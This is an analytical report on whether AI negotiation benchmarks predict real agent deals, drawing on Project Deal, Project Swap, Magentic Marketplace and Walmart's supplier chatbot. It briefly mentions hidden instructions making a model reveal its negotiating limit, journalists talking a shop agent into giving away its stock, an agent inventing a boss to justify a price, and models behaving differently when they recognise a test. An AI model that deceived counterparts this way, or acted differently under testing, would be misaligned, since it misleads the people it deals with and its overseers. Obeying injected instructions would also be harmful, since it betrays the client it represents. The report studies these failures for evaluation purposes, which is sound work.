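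| o3 gets good prices in both roles | Consumer products and bilateral trade | Conceptual |
| One order of models holds across games | Shared models change places with the role and the measure | Not supported where a comparison is possible |
| Generous limits weaken buyers | NegotiationArena and consumer products | Conceptual, though some newer models never overpaid |
| High opening prices raise final prices | NegotiationArena, an apartment rental and shopping | Conceptual, with uneven effects between models |
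| The choice of model matters more for sellers | Supported by the consumer study, contradicted by NegotiationArena | Conflicting results |
| Adversaries lower success in the Scoreable Games | The fall for GPT-4 reversed for GPT-4o mini | Original code with other models, not replicated |

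## What benchmarks show about deployed deals between agents

Even the best-supported findings, such as much stronger models getting better prices, mostly come from negotiations that researchers set up. A firm that applies such a finding to its own deals assumes that it will use the same model for a similar task, against similar counterparts, and with similar incentives and safeguards. The finding should carry over if all four assumptions hold. It may still apply if one of them fails, but the firm then needs some other reason to believe it.

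| Premise | In a typical benchmark | In a real deal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | A named version with fixed settings | Perhaps a later version, with different instructions, tools and memory |
| Similar task | Exact payoffs and an assigned counterpart | Vague wishes and a choice of whom to deal with |
| Similar counterparts | Language models from a fixed list | People, another firm's agent, or someone trying to trick the agent |
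| Similar incentives and safeguards | A score, and deals that bind at once | Money, reputation, contracts, approval steps and future dealings |

A firm can fairly easily check that its model matches the one tested by asking its provider for the exact version and settings. The inference from benchmark to deployment usually fails because the tasks differ. In the 40/60 game, the seller has a fixed limit of 40, but someone selling an old bicycle rarely has such a number in mind. They might accept 40 from a neighbour but not from a stranger, and they may not know this until somebody makes an offer. A benchmark can't easily leave the payoffs this vague, because a program needs exact payoffs to calculate a score.

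### Project Deal: real goods in four parallel markets

Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, came closer to a real task by having agents trade things that people owned. In interviews of less than ten minutes each, Claude asked 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Their answers became the agents' instructions. Each participant had a budget of $100. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, and the participants couldn't step in.

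The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Haiku 4.5. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't know which one it was until they had answered a survey. Because the same people offered the same goods in every market, the researchers could compare what an item sold for under each model.

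The table gives the estimated effects on price. The intervals are approximate and follow from the published estimates and p-values.

| Comparison | Effect on price | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller has Opus instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Buyer has Opus instead of Haiku | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Seller asked for aggressive bargaining, after adjusting for asking prices | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
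| Buyer asked for aggressive bargaining | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

The average price was $20.05, so having Opus was worth about 13% of the price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. Participants also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku.

Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more for the items they sold. But they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once the researchers accounted for this, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

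That conclusion is less secure than the model effect. The researchers assigned the models at random, but the participants chose their own instructions, and Claude judged which instructions were aggressive by reading the interviews. The last interval in the table also includes a saving of $3.30 for aggressive buyers, more than the estimated benefit of having Opus.

The estimate of the model effect is also limited because only completed deals have a price. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate how much better Opus agents bargained if those agents were better at finding good opportunities.

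The two price effects nearly cancel. By these estimates, switching both the buyer and the seller from Haiku to Opus would raise the price by only 23 cents. On price, a stronger agent therefore mostly moves money from one client to another. Its extra deals might add value, or they might be deals that other agents would otherwise have made. The real market, where every agent had Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199 each.

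Participants rated their deals as equally fair with either model (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 is the middle of the scale). Twenty-eight people had each model once in the mixed markets, and 17 of them preferred their results with Opus. With so few people, the true share who prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. The survey therefore can't show that clients are indifferent, but it suggests that a firm could miss a price gap of this size if it monitored its agents only through client satisfaction surveys.

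The experiment covered volunteers from one company, models from one family, and goods with a median price of $12. One participant asked for a friendly agent so that his coworkers wouldn't think of him as a haggler. People selling a car to a stranger might care much less about how they come across and much more about the price. Anthropic also says that agents shouldn't be deployed to close deals without any human sign-off.

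### Project Swap: how well does the agent know its client?

One agent in Project Deal bought its client a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A benchmark that scored only the price could have counted this as a good deal.

Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Swap* (September 2026), measured this kind of mistake. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then went to a trading floor to swap the books. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could compare each person's ranking with their agent's.

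On average, an agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with its client's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But if an agent swapped one book for another that it ranked higher, and the two were a random pair from the list, the client would have preferred to keep the original 39% of the time. Actual swaps may go better, since large differences in appeal are easier to guess than small ones.

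Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their clients. Suppose a client values book A at 10 points, book B at 7 and book C at 3. An agent that wrongly thinks the client prefers C and skilfully trades for it leaves the client 7 points worse off than with A. An agent that knows the client's taste but trades clumsily and ends up with B leaves the client only 3 points worse off. A benchmark that gives each agent its client's exact valuations would detect clumsy trading but miss errors about the client's taste, which Anthropic found to be the larger source of loss.

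The researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic reports that half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to ensure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often but scored only 0.02 points lower, while the gap between Opus and Haiku was 0.12 points. Because the researchers wrote these instructions themselves, the comparison is better evidence than Project Deal's that the model matters more than the instructions. However, both experiments used Claude models and Anthropic staff.

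However, those scores use Claude's ranking of the books instead of the clients' own, so the 0.12 points measure how much better Opus was at getting books that Claude thought the client would like. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, which implies a rank correlation of roughly 0.3. If the score rises evenly with rank, a gain of 0.12 on Claude's ranking would correspond to a gain of only about 0.04 on the client's own. This rough estimate suggests that a longer interview could help some clients more than a stronger model would. Researchers could test this by randomly varying interview length and scoring every outcome on the client's own ranking.

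### Choosing whom to deal with

Most benchmarks also assign each agent a counterpart, but a real buyer first has to find a seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market built at Microsoft that includes this step. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive order proposals and pay. The experiments used invented customers and businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

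The best models came close to the maximum total benefit only when the search tool worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

A two-party benchmark can't detect this bias, and its usual score could even reward it. Suppose a buyer values an item at 60. The first seller to respond has a cost of 50 and agrees to a price of 52, so the buyer gets 80% of the surplus, a gain of 8. A slower seller has a cost of 30 and would have agreed to an even split at 45, for a gain of 15. The buyer got a larger share of the surplus from the first seller but gained 7 less than it would have from the second.

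*Magentic Marketplace* is a simulation, so the size of the advantage could be very different in a real market. But consumer agents already in use also seem to consider few options. Andreessen Horowitz's *Welcome to the B2A Economy* reports that Muse, a shopping and errands app from Meta, almost always starts by searching Meta's own catalogue and takes at most 50 options from it. When it also browses the web, it looks at three product pages on average. A benchmark of Muse's haggling wouldn't show whether its search had missed a better seller.

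### At Walmart, the other side is a person

Walmart has used software for years to negotiate with human suppliers, so these are not deals between two AI agents. CWI's *Negotiating with a robot* describes how Walmart gives its budgets and needs to a chatbot made by Pactum, and the chatbot then negotiates with the suppliers. Walmart used it for supplies such as shopping carts, not for the products on its shelves.

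People also do much of the work before the chatbot starts. According to Fortune (2021), experts from Pactum ask the client what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality, what trade-offs it would make among these, and what it will never accept. The answers resemble the score sheet that a benchmark gives its agents. Corporate buyers can therefore meet the task premise better than someone selling an old bicycle, if the experts ask the right questions.

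Results from a tournament between language models don't show how a model would do against Walmart's suppliers, because the suppliers are people. Michelle Vaccaro, who analysed the MIT competition, says in Clubic's article that what works against an AI agent differs from what works against a human. For example, hidden instructions in a message can make a language model reveal its negotiating limit, but would only confuse a supplier's sales manager. The business students in *PieArena* are more like Walmart's suppliers, but they negotiated invented cases and had no customer to lose.

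Walmart's published results also measure different things from a benchmark. ProcureCon Supply Chain, quoting the Harvard Business Review, reports that a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%. (It gives the number of suppliers as both 89 and 100.) Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, citing Bloomberg, says that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator and that it closed deals in days instead of weeks. Pactum's *Capture savings* gives 82% for a later campaign on payment terms, though this is the vendor's own claim.

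These numbers don't measure how good the terms were. Suppliers might like a chatbot because it is quick, or because it concedes more than a person would. Pactum also had a reason to value agreement regardless of the terms, since in 2021 its charges included $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation.

For many suppliers, though, the most relevant comparison may be with no negotiation rather than with the prices human negotiators get. According to an interview in Procurement Magazine (2026), major contracts still need human judgement, but the vast majority of suppliers never negotiate with the buyer's staff because the staff don't have time. Even an agent that ranked last in an arena could save the buyer money if it got a small discount from one of these suppliers. By July 2026, Procurement Magazine was describing Walmart's use of Pactum for payment terms and price discounts as deployment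 at scale.

Consumers are also starting to use agents to bargain with firms. The Business Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* reports that a reviewer used Muse to get refunds and buy items at half their retail price. It also notes that Amazon has blocked shopping by agents, and that other firms might use their own agents to detect such purchases and charge a different price or fulfil them more slowly. A discount that Muse gets this year is therefore weak evidence of what it will get once sellers have adapted. A benchmark has the same limitation if its counterparts don't adapt their tactics to the agents they meet.

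### Approval steps, contracts and future dealings

Safeguards in deployment can prevent a failure that looks serious in a benchmark. GPT-4.1 sometimes sold to o3 below cost, but a firm could stop every such sale with a program that rejects any price below cost before the deal becomes final.

Approval steps also change the negotiation. In *PieArena*, an agent that invents a boss who won't approve the price is lying, but the same claim may be true in a firm where a manager signs off on deals. The need for approval can give the agent a reason to hold out, and it can also annoy a supplier who thought the deal was done. Clubic, drawing on a Financial Times report about Anthropic's planned negotiation norms, says the company wants to know when an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document that states the agent's task and rules.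 A benchmark in which agents never consult anyone can't show whether a model asks for approval at the right moments.

Counting future dealings can change which agent is better. Suppose an aggressive agent saves a firm $500 on a contract and a milder one saves $400. If the aggressive agent makes the supplier 10 percentage points more likely to leave, and replacing the supplier costs $2,000, the expected extra cost is $200, so the milder agent is better by $100. A benchmark that scores only the one deal would rank the aggressive agent higher. The MIT results on warmth also leave out future dealings.

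*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies agent economies partly by how permeable they are, meaning how connected they are to the human economy. A price arena is almost impermeable, because a bad deal loses only play money. In Project Deal, three of the four markets were impermeable, and the fourth led to exchanges of real goods. Tomašev and colleagues expect the emerging agent economy to be highly permeable, so mistakes could spread to people who never used an agent.

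Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that a single model is the wrong scale at which to test for good behaviour when agents with many owners deal with each other. Prices and conventions would then result from many deals combined, and a person harmed by the outcome might find nobody with the authority to put it right. A pairwise benchmark can't measure this, even if it predicts each deal correctly. Simulated markets such as Vending-Bench Arena can reveal some group effects, such as cartels, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

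### Existence and direction, frequency and cost

A single case in a benchmark can show that an agent is capable of a failure. If an agent reveals its client's limit in a test, a firm that uses it should check whether the same conditions could arise in its own deals. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock. The journalists were not typical customers, but unusual customers can also cause real losses. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that an agent won't fail, because the test may not have included anyone as persistent as the journalists.

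Benchmarks can also support a claim about the direction of an effect, especially when that direction holds across different games. *The Automated but Risky Game* found that weaker models got worse prices, and Anthropic notes that Project Deal led to a similar conclusion with real goods. The size of the effect was less consistent. Buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more in the benchmark, compared with 12% of the average price in Project Deal. Sellers' losses were close, at 14% and 13%, but this may be a coincidence because the studies used different models and products.

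The direction of an effect is less likely to carry over to deployed deals when it depends on details of the game. For example, knowing the other side's exact limits helped some models and hurt others when they could talk, but it hurt all the models tested in the silent auction. A firm would need to know which of these situations its own deals resemble.

A benchmark can't by itself show how often a failure will happen in use, because that also depends on how often the firm meets the conditions that cause it. For a set of situations, numbered *k*, the rate in use is

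rate in use = sum over *k* of (share of deals in situation *k*) × (failure rate in situation *k*)

At best, a benchmark estimates the failure rates. In hopeless negotiations, GPT-4.1 sold below cost 11.5% of the time with o3 and never with the other models. If a tenth of a firm's negotiations are hopeless and a fifth of its buyers use o3, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 11.5%, or about 2 bad sales per 1,000 negotiations. If both shares are a half, the result is about 29 per 1,000. An automatic price check would bring either figure close to zero. The firm's losses are even harder to predict, because they also depend on the size of each loss and whether the firm can cancel the deal.

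### What field data would have to record

To estimate frequency and cost, researchers need records of negotiations that would have taken place anyway, including those that reached an impasse or were abandoned. Andreessen Horowitz took a step in this direction by testing consumer agents in 11,307 completed runs and comparing the results with data on what people actually spend. But its team wrote the prompts, the agents were mostly choosing products instead of bargaining, and the count leaves out runs that failed.

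Each record should include the agent's model and instructions, what the client wanted before the talks began, whether the other side was a person or another agent, and any changes made at the approval stage. Some problems with a deal appear only later, so the researchers would have to follow up on deliveries, refunds, disputes and whether the two sides dealt with each other again.

Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If reviewers check *n* independent deals and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Project Deal's real market produced 186 deals. If reviewers found no failures in a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 deals with no failures.

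To measure what a better agent is worth, a firm could randomly assign each negotiation to one of two models, or to either an agent or an employee. Suppose final prices typically vary by 15% around what the firm expects to pay. Detecting a 2% difference in price with 80% probability would take about 880 completed deals in each group. A large retailer could complete that many in a single campaign, but most small firms couldn't.

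Random assignment within one market can still give misleading results if the agents compete for the same deals. In Project Deal's mixed markets, an Opus agent might have gained partly by taking opportunities from Haiku agents. That gain would disappear if everyone switched to Opus. To estimate the effect of such a switch, researchers would have to assign whole markets to one model or the other and compare the markets' total gains. Firms have good reasons to keep contract terms secret, but they could publish deal rates, average discounts and dispute rates for each group without naming a supplier or a price.
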